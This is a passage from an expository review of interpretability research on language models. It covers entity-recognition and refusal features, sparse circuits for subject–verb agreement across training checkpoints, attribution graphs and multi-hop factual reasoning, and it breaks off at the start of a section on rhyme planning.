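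To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

Part of this mechanism is ordered, since recognition of the name affects the refusal features, which then affect the answer. It is also incomplete, because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

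The suppression also depends on whether the model recognizes the name, which it can do without being able to recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

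## Sparse features and training checkpoints: subject–verb agreement

A model has to store associations one by one to recall facts, but it can make a verb agree with its subject by relying on a rule of grammar that covers every noun. A singular subject takes "is" and a plural one takes "are", however many words separate them.

The words between subject and verb make agreement a good test of whether a model uses a structural rule or a shortcut. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is". It would still be right whenever the subject comes directly before the verb, so only sentences with a distractor, a noun of the other number between subject and verb, reveal the shortcut. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes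 how researchers have long used agreement to test how well language models handle syntax. In an early example from 2016, Linzen and colleagues studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

"The keys to the cabinet" doesn't rule out the shortcut of matching the verb to the first noun, because that noun is also the subject. Relative clauses help rule out such shortcuts. In "The athlete that the managers like", the verb "like" agrees with the second noun, and the next verb has to agree with the first.

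### Circuits built from features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Heads and neurons often serve several purposes at once, so they built their circuits from features instead. To find the features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of every attention layer and MLP. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation *x* as

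*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

where each *v* is a feature's fixed direction, each *f* is how active that feature is, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept them in the circuits as separate nodes, so the circuits contain some parts that nobody can interpret.

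They then compared sentences that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Patching a feature's value from one sentence into the other would show how much it affects the choice between "is" and "are". There are too many features to patch one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects:

estimated effect = slope × (value in the other sentence − value in this sentence)

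The slope is the rate at which the model's preference changes with the feature's activity. If a plural feature rises from 0 to 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. Because the slope can vary between the two values, the researchers sampled it at ten points in that range. They kept the features and errors with effects above a threshold, and selected the connections between them in a similar way.

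In the feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favors feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward, because earlier components respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words. According to Yao and colleagues, later work found MLP neuron circuits as sparse as feature circuits. Yao and colleagues also report that Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits have fewer than 250 nodes in both Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2 2B.

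### Different routes for near and distant subjects

Marks and colleagues studied four sentence structures:

| Structure | Example before the verb | Does the verb agree with the nearest noun? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | Yes |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | Yes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | No |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | No |

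For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until the circuit had only 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. Its two pathways both start with features that detect the subject's number. One pathway promotes matching verb forms directly. The other uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and carries the number to the end of the clause, where features promote singular or plural verbs.

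Marks and colleagues call this an interpretable algorithm, but the labeled circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on these sentences.

The circuit overlaps considerably with the one for prepositional phrases, and less with the circuits for simple sentences and for verbs within a relative clause. Pythia-70M thus uses many of the same components for two different grammatical structures when the subject is far from the verb, but partly different components when the subject is the nearest noun.

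*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar division in the same model. For verbs in a relative clause, it finds a "0-hop" circuit that needs no attention, because the relevant noun is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. For distant subjects, it finds a "1-hop" circuit that runs directly from the subject to the final position. It also finds a "2-hop" circuit, in which singular and plural features compete to control a feature that selects plural verbs.

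The 0-hop circuit could be a source of errors. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so its components might push the model toward "is". If this conjecture is right, ablating the features specific to that circuit should reduce such errors.

### One number signal in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a simpler mechanism in Gemma 2B, another Google model, using sentences with a relative clause between the subject and its verb. Patching showed that the subject's number reaches the final position mainly through head 13.7. A single neuron in the same layer's MLP then has the largest effect on the verb. Neurons in this model can take large negative as well as positive values, and this one promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when positive and singular forms such as "is" and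 "has" when negative. It does the same for the Spanish verbs in the study.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then calculated the direction along which the head's output varies most. Singular and plural subjects fell on opposite sides. When they added this direction, found in English, to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it from the output on sentences with plural subjects switched the model to singular verbs. Apart from the verbs, the model's top predictions hardly changed.

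This is strong evidence of an intermediate result. The signal represents number independently of the particular words, and later components use it in both languages. In the name task, by contrast, Franco and colleagues found that signals between components were often specific to one language.

The researchers found heads with the same role in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. They chose the strength of the intervention by trying values on separate examples, so the experiment shows that the signal can control the verb but not that it normally does so alone. English and Spanish both mark number on nouns and verbs, so the result might not extend to more distant languages.

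### GPT-2 small and medium

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, searched for the part of GPT-2 that computes the subject's number. In one attention or MLP block at a time, they trained a mask that switches neurons on or off. The training favored small masks that made the block's outputs similar when subjects had the same number and different otherwise. They then ablated the neurons the mask selected.

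In GPT-2 small, the largest effect came from the attention block in layer 6. Ablating its circuit made the model substantially worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while ablating random sets of the same size did no harm. Lepori and colleagues had found the circuit using sentences with one intervening noun, but ablating it also hurt performance on sentences with two, such as "the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate". They found a different circuit, in the first MLP, by searching for where the model computes the number of individual nouns. Ablating that circuit reduced agreement almost to chance. GPT-2 small therefore seems to determine each noun's number early and relate the subject to the verb later.

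In GPT-2 medium, ablating an early MLP circuit for the number of individual nouns again reduced agreement accuracy almost to chance. Lepori and colleagues also searched for circuits that compute the subject's number at the position where the model predicts the verb, but ablating any one of these had little effect on agreement. They suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, which their method would miss because it ablates one block at a time.

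They also studied reflexive pronouns, which have to match the number of the noun they refer to, as in "the consultants injured themselves". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for these pronouns is in the same attention block as the agreement circuit, but the two share few neurons. So even closely related grammar rules may not rely on a shared signal for number.

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, built a circuit from attention heads alone. He started with prompts consisting of a single name, such as "Alice", and added heads to cope with harder prompts:

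| Prompts | Heads in the circuit (of 144) | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single name | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural, such as "Alice and Bob" | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| All variations combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The growth in size might suggest that GPT-2 small needs a separate rule for each variation. Africa is skeptical of drawing conclusions from the circuit's poor scores, because his search added heads one at a time and could miss combinations that only work together. The prompts are also a weak test of agreement. The word "and" makes "Alice and Bob" plural, so the model doesn't have to recognize a plural noun or ignore a distractor.

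### Agreement during training

Yao and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement across checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which are copies of the model saved during training. Their test sentences had a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "The guard near the doctors". The sentences came in pairs that differed only in the subject's number, and a pair counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Since the second noun stays the same within a pair, a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would score zero.

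Their basic measure is the agreement gap, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. From it they computed two scores for any group of components:

necessity = (original gap − gap after mean ablation) / original gap

sufficiency = (original gap − gap after swap) / (original gap − gap in the other sentence)

The swap replaces the components' activations with those from the other sentence in the pair. In the second formula, all gaps are for the original sentence's verb, so the gap in the other sentence is negative. A sufficiency of 1 means that swapping these components has the same effect as changing the subject's number.

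At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position and estimated how many they needed for both scores to reach 50%. They also scored each attention head at the final position, taking the lower of its two scores:

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
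| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model had already learned the task by the first row. Up to step 512 it always preferred singular verbs, but by step 2,000 its accuracy was 99.0%. Over the rest of training, the number of neurons fell sharply and head 13.7 replaced head 15.7 as the main carrier of number. (That Gemma 2B's main head is also 13.7 is a coincidence.)

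Of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. However, path patching showed that the important neurons mostly worked through head 15.7 early in training and through head 13.7 at the end.

The researchers repeated the analysis on ten versions of Pythia-410M, each trained from a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. The eight versions with ordinary training runs needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons at step 2,000, but only 6 to 58 at the end. The leading head changed in six of the ten versions, and none kept the same three top heads. The leading head moved to an earlier layer in some versions and to a later one in others.

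The two remaining versions had sudden setbacks during training. In one, agreement stayed intact, but none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in the final set. A model can therefore keep the same behavior while replacing the neurons most responsible for it. The other version lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, relearned it, and still needed 255 neurons at the end.

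### The finished circuit in Pythia-1B

For the last checkpoint, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and head 13.7. Swapping the circuit's activations moved the agreement gap from 3.48 to −2.29, while changing the subject itself moved it to −3.48. The swap produced 83% of the full shift, so the circuit's sufficiency is 83%, and its necessity is 78%.

Ten of the neurons operate at the subject's position. They are strongly active on plural nouns and almost inactive on singular nouns and words that aren't nouns, so the circuit seems to represent a singular subject by the absence of a plural signal. The features in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* show a similar asymmetry, and the circuit in that study appears to suppress plural verbs by default.

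Head 13.7 carries the signal to the final position. One dimension of its 256-dimensional output accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement. Of the other eight neurons, three promote the correct verb form and five oppose it. Ablating all five widened the gap by about 25%. These five resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which also oppose the correct answer.

The researchers found this circuit using prepositional phrases alone, then tested it on other sentences:

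| Text before the verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences, such as "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs, and with an opening phrase, as in "At the office, the guard near the doctors". With the opening phrase, the subject is no longer the first noun. The model's agreement gap on these sentences was large, so a rule of agreeing with the first noun can't explain its behavior.

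The circuit's sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", although the full model still handled these sentences well. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that determine the verb form may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. In that case, other neurons could use the same number signal after an adverb.

The circuit also leaves out some of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP at the subject's position because ablating it disrupted predictions generally, but they think it may construct the number signal. They also omitted head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition, which carry part of the signal. By the end of training, head 13.7 receives the subject's number from the preposition as well as from the subject, though the subject has about twice the effect. In Gemma 2B, the word "that" and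 the verb after it similarly pick up the subject's number in the middle layers. These findings, together with the boundary features in Pythia-70M, suggest that models often relay number through the words that open an intervening phrase.

### A stable algorithm with changing parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had already traced circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, that study found that the underlying algorithm stayed stable, although the circuit's components and size could change. It examined whole attention heads and MLPs, and the changes in Pythia-1B show that the reorganization extends to individual neurons.

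The results of both studies are consistent with a procedure in which the model detects the subject's number, moves this information to the final position and chooses a verb form. But quite different mechanisms would fit this description. At step 2,000, the 555 neurons could be general plural detectors, or they could include separate detectors for "doctors", "pilots" and other nouns. The sentences used only 16 subject nouns, so it is also unclear whether agreement circuits extracted from different word-frequency bands would match. Testing the early neurons on many new nouns would show whether the model began with word-specific rules and later replaced them with a general one.

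Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to modular addition, where a general method replaced memorized answers. The two cases are only partly alike, because accuracy on unseen pairs rose in modular addition, while Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end of training.

### Choosing the right noun

The number signal meets one of the main requirements for an algorithm because it is a definite intermediate result, and changing it changes the verb across several constructions and, in Gemma 2B, across two languages. The evidence is weaker for the hard step in agreement, identifying which noun is the subject.

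Yao and colleagues' circuit explains how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not why head 13.7 selects that number over the distractor's. Their swaps can't show why, because the distractor is the same in both sentences of a pair. The boundary detectors in Pythia-70M are a better candidate for the mechanism that tracks sentence structure, though they come from the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21.

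The remaining errors also concern this step. At the end of training, Pythia-1B got 10 of 192 pairs wrong, and its errors occurred where the distractor's number differed from the subject's. People make similar mistakes, which linguists call agreement attraction. A model that applied the structural rule exactly would ignore the distractor, so the distractor's number must still affect the model's choice of verb.

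Pythia-1B could make these errors without relying on a nearest-noun heuristic. Head 13.7 might sometimes pick up the distractor's number, which would be a fault in one step of an otherwise uniform procedure. Or the head might carry the right number but be outweighed by a separate route from the nearest noun, as one would expect if heuristics were competing. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking which number the head's one-dimensional signal represents in the sentences the model gets wrong.

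## Attribution graphs: two-step and longer factual reasoning

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas, which the prompt never names, would be the bridge entity, or intermediate answer. The model could also go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" through a learned association. The first procedure is a short algorithm that should work for any chain of facts the model has learned, while the association would not help with the same question about Oakland.

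### Early tests for a hidden step

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for bridge entities in prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They tested the first reasoning step by changing a prompt to describe Wonder instead of someone else and checking whether the model's internal recall of him increased. They tested the second step by increasing this recall and checking whether the model made better use of what it knew about his mother.

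For some relation types, models used this route in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

A correct answer is weak evidence of two-step reasoning if the model could have reached it another way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) defines a shortcut as a way of answering correctly from only part of the question. For example, if a model also completed "the capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", its success on the full question would be no evidence that it had used the words "the state containing". The paper also requires models to answer immediately, because a model that first writes "Texas" no longer has to find the bridge entity internally.

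### How researchers make an attribution graph

Attribution graphs offer a more detailed view, since they trace a model's computation on one prompt from the input words to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they make these graphs, which their colleagues at Anthropic then used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has six steps:

1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLPs will output. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
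2. **Build a replacement model.** The researchers substitute the transcoder for the model's MLPs and keep its attention layers.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors from normalization at their values in the original model.
4. **Calculate the connections.** With these parts fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. If a Dallas feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the Texas feature's input.
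5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing those with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, while the graph accounts for about 20% less of the behavior.
6. **Group the features by hand.** The researchers combine features with related meanings and similar roles.

The last step is needed because single features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A group labeled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts.

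### Why a graph is a hypothesis

After the correction in step 3, the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Without the correction, the transcoder's reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had excluded the easiest prompts.

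Changing the same features in both models gives a better comparison. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that the activations changed in exactly the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less certain than single connections.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(B)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as the right year. A graph of the name task in GPT-2 small would probably have the same problem. It could show that the model copied "Mary", but not what made the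 name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the main step of that circuit.

The cross-layer design can also hide intermediate steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared it with a design that has a separate transcoder for each layer. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. The researchers acknowledge that if the interaction occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents that model.

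Researchers therefore test a graph by changing groups of features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring the results, which reduces the risk of fitting their interpretation to them. Certain effects still have to match the graph, because the method holds activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer and so constrains what happens before it. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

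### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for this prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, with a smaller contribution from features for the word "state". In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features promote "Austin" directly and through features specific to that word.

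The graph also has a direct connection from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, which bypasses the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt, alongside shortcut reasoning.

The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the capital-promoting group and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. Inhibiting the capital-promoting group made the model give answers that were not capitals.

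These results suggest that the second step works much like the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found for single facts. One signal favors words connected with Texas, another favors capitals, and both favor "Austin". The overall procedure can still be an algorithm, because in this graph the Texas signal comes mainly from an earlier step.

The most direct test of that earlier step was to replace its result. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. They then inhibited the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is what one would expect if a later step looks up the capital of whatever state the earlier step supplies.

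Similar swaps worked with places that aren't U.S. states, but some required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. That would make the second step somewhat narrower than a general rule for finding the capital of any place.

### How much the shortcut contributes

None of these experiments measures what share of the answer comes from the shortcut. The swap shows that a strong California signal can outweigh the shortcut, but the researchers chose how strong to make that signal. A more informative test would set the Texas features to zero and measure how much of the preference for "Austin" remained, although self-repair could make the remainder larger than the shortcut's normal contribution.

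The direct connection could also be partly an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder. Suppose a late MLP in Claude 3.5 Haiku promotes "Austin" only in response to a Texas signal. An early Dallas feature in the transcoder can write to that late layer, so it could learn to predict the MLP's output without any Texas feature. Training may encourage this, because it penalizes active features, and one feature that writes to several layers can incur a smaller penalty than two features. The graph would then contain a one-step path even though the model takes two steps.

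Replications in other models give some reason to think the shortcut is real. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic and four other organizations, describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activate before "say Austin" features, and direct paths again run from Dallas to Austin. The first release of the software for these replications used a separate transcoder for each layer. If this graph was also made that way, compression across layers cannot explain its direct paths.

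The same group calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because each one describes one run on one prompt. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not whether it uses the same steps for other cities. The group also warns that transcoders can "shatter" smooth structures into separate pieces. For addition, for instance, attribution graphs contain features for particular combinations of digits but do not recover the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Attribution graphs can therefore make a general procedure look more like a collection of special cases than it is.

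### Fifty questions and plain neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder, so there are no error nodes. The method still estimates each neuron's influence in a simplified, linear version of the model, but the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

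Earlier comparisons, such as Marks and colleagues' on subject–verb agreement, had suggested that neuron circuits were too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues argue that the circuits were so large partly because earlier work measured the numbers in an MLP's output vector, which mix the contributions of many neurons. When Arora and colleagues instead measured each neuron's activity before this mixing, their circuits for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

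They then wrote 50 questions about state capitals for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas question, their method found 257 influential neurons. They hand-picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The researchers multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fit the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

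One neuron in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group. Scaling its activity between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions tested. A two-step procedure that stopped after the first step would give the same answer. The result also shows that many questions share a component of the second step, which the graph of a single prompt can't establish.

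The evidence for the rest of the chain is more selective. The 23 neurons are 9% of those the method found, and the researchers chose them knowing which groups to expect. Some of the other 234 could encode a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas, so the supposed city neurons already carry some information about the state. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, and the "Texas" neurons are in layers 6 and 21. The model may narrow down the state gradually rather than in a single step.

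### Answers that appear before the bridge

The strongest evidence against step-by-step reasoning comes from longer questions. If a model works through a chain of facts in order, the first bridge entity should form before the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in GPT-J and Llama3-8B with questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that combines up to four facts in one question and lists each intermediate answer.

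Their main analysis used only questions for which a model had correctly answered both the full question and each of its single-fact steps. Llama3-8B did so for 609 two-step, 330 three-step and 275 four-step questions.

They used Patchscopes to find out which entities an activation represents. They copied the activation into a placeholder at the end of an unrelated prompt that lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and let the model continue the text. If the continuation mentioned an entity from the question's chain, they counted that entity as decodable. They did this at every layer for the last token of the subject and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

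In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the results were:

| Question | First bridge entity, at the subject (average layer) | Final answer, at the last token (average layer) | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| Three steps | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| Four steps | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

On four-step questions, the final answer was decodable more than a layer before the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. This is hard to reconcile with a strict chain, because information can't move back to an earlier layer. For example, a representation that forms at the subject in layer 5 can't affect the last token in layer 4.

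The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The percentages cover only questions where both entities were decodable, which were 116 of the 275 four-step questions. The averages show an inversion relative to the first bridge entity in only one of the two models. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer, with averages of 5.37 and 9.47 on four-step questions.

Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where it can produce random text that may happen to mention a common country or city in the chain. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. The answer still came first on four-step questions in Llama3-8B, but its average lead shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with one version of this filter and 0.78 with another.

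### Recall and extraction

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues extend the account of single-fact recall in which early MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and attention later extracts the relevant one. They propose that recall also happens across the words of a question. By the end of the Dallas prompt, for example, the words "capital" and "state" could make some state capitals more likely before the model has identified Texas as the state. Later attention layers would then select from everything the model has recalled at the different positions.

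They express this as a mixture of routes to the answer:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(answer given chain) + P(direct) × P(answer given direct) + other routes

Here "chain" means recalling each entity in order, and "direct" means recalling the answer without the bridge entities. In an invented example, the chain has a weight of 0.7 and gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9, while the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6. The total probability of "Austin" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. Liu and colleagues use the formula to motivate their experiments and do not estimate the weights.

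The Dallas graph fits this formula well, because it also contains a chain and a direct route. The two accounts differ mainly on which route matters more, and that may vary with the model and the question length. Liu and colleagues suggest that chains look dominant in earlier work because most of it studied two-step questions built from fixed templates.

Some results fit either account. According to Liu and colleagues, Biran and colleagues showed in 2024 that copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones improves answers to multistep questions. The original explanation was that models sometimes find the bridge entity when too few layers remain for the next step. Liu and colleagues argue that the copying instead makes up for weak early recall of the later entities.

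### Whether the model uses what researchers can decode

An entity that researchers can decode from an activation may have no effect on the model's output. The early trace of the answer in Llama3-8B could be a weak by-product that later layers don't use. The model might also be using a bridge entity before Patchscopes can decode it.

In a related causal test, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting activations, and copied them one at a time into a normal run. The more a copied activation lowered the probability of the correct answer, the more the answer depended on that activation.

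In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and their effect increased with the number of steps. In Llama3-8B, activations at the last tokens mattered much less than those at the subject, so the early answer has little influence. Yet Llama3-8B provides the clearest evidence of inversion, because its final answer appears before the first bridge entity on average.

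Liu and colleagues interpret early recall of the answer as an "intuition-like" signal that can bias the final choice and matters more in weaker models, but they acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis. The GPT-J results for four-step questions rest on only 42 examples.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, provide causal evidence for ordered steps. They measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 Large affected the bridge entity and the final answer on 100 two-step questions from MQuAKE. Heads that mainly affected the bridge entity tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the answer, though many heads affected both.

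This supports a chain with overlapping stages for two-step questions. Liu and colleagues also found that the bridge entity came first on average in these questions. For four-step questions, there is no comparable evidence that each bridge entity is necessary for the next. Replacing the second or third entity in a long chain, as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, would test whether later entities depend on earlier ones.

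### When a model knows every fact but answers wrongly

The same MQuAKE data show how often models fail to combine facts that they know. The following percentages, calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts, are the share of full questions that each model answered correctly when it could answer every single-fact question in the chain:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
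| GPT-J | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama3-8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

A program that applied the same reliable lookup at each step would answer almost all of these questions. The models' lower scores could mean that they rely on direct associations that exist for only some chains, or that they follow a chain but often lose or fail to use an intermediate result. Llama3-8B seems to do no worse on four-step questions than on three-step ones, which is odd if every step adds another chance of failure. But the two sets of questions involve different facts, so the comparison is rough.

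Liu and colleagues found that when the model answered wrongly, later entities were less decodable in early layers, especially at the last token. They take this as a sign of insufficient early recall. But a broken chain might produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

Editing facts provides another test. If a model uses the same stored fact in simple and multistep questions, changing the fact should change both answers. Zhao and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL using ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues. The edited model gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the multistep questions that depended on it. GPT-2 XL's general weakness at multistep questions probably explains part of this gap.

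Zhao and colleagues traced a circuit for each multistep question, then fine-tuned only the components in that circuit. Multistep accuracy rose to 49.0%, compared with 25.6% for similar fine-tuning without this restriction. The comparison gives their method an advantage, because tracing the circuit required prompts that chained the relevant facts together. It still suggests that multistep questions depend on components that edits based on single facts leave unchanged.

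The structure of a transformer may explain this. Each layer runs only once, so a model that has just found "Texas" can look up its capital only in later layers. An edit that changes the fact in an early layer may therefore not affect the second step. This is more plausible because Hochman and colleagues found that most single facts have an alternative path ending in much later layers. Unlike a computer program, which can call the same lookup function twice, a transformer that chains facts may need a second copy of each fact in a layer late enough for the second step to use, and its chain will fail wherever that copy is missing.

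## Probing and steering: planning a rhyme

When a model answers a question that links Dallas to Texas to Austin, the whole chain has to fit into the layers that compute one word. Finishing a couplet takes a whole line, which the model writes one token at a time, and only the last word has to rhyme. The model could improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyming word only when it gets to the end. Or it could plan, choosing one or more candidate words before the line begins and then writing a line that leads to one of them.

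A transformer can in principle either plan a rhyme or improvise one. Planning is possible because a candidate rhyme word that forms at the line break stays available to attention while the model writes the rest of the line. Improvising is simpler, but it can lead to a point where no rhyming word makes sense.

### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model creates at an earlier position a representation of some property of a later word, such as its sound. In backward planning, it uses that representation to produce the words in between.

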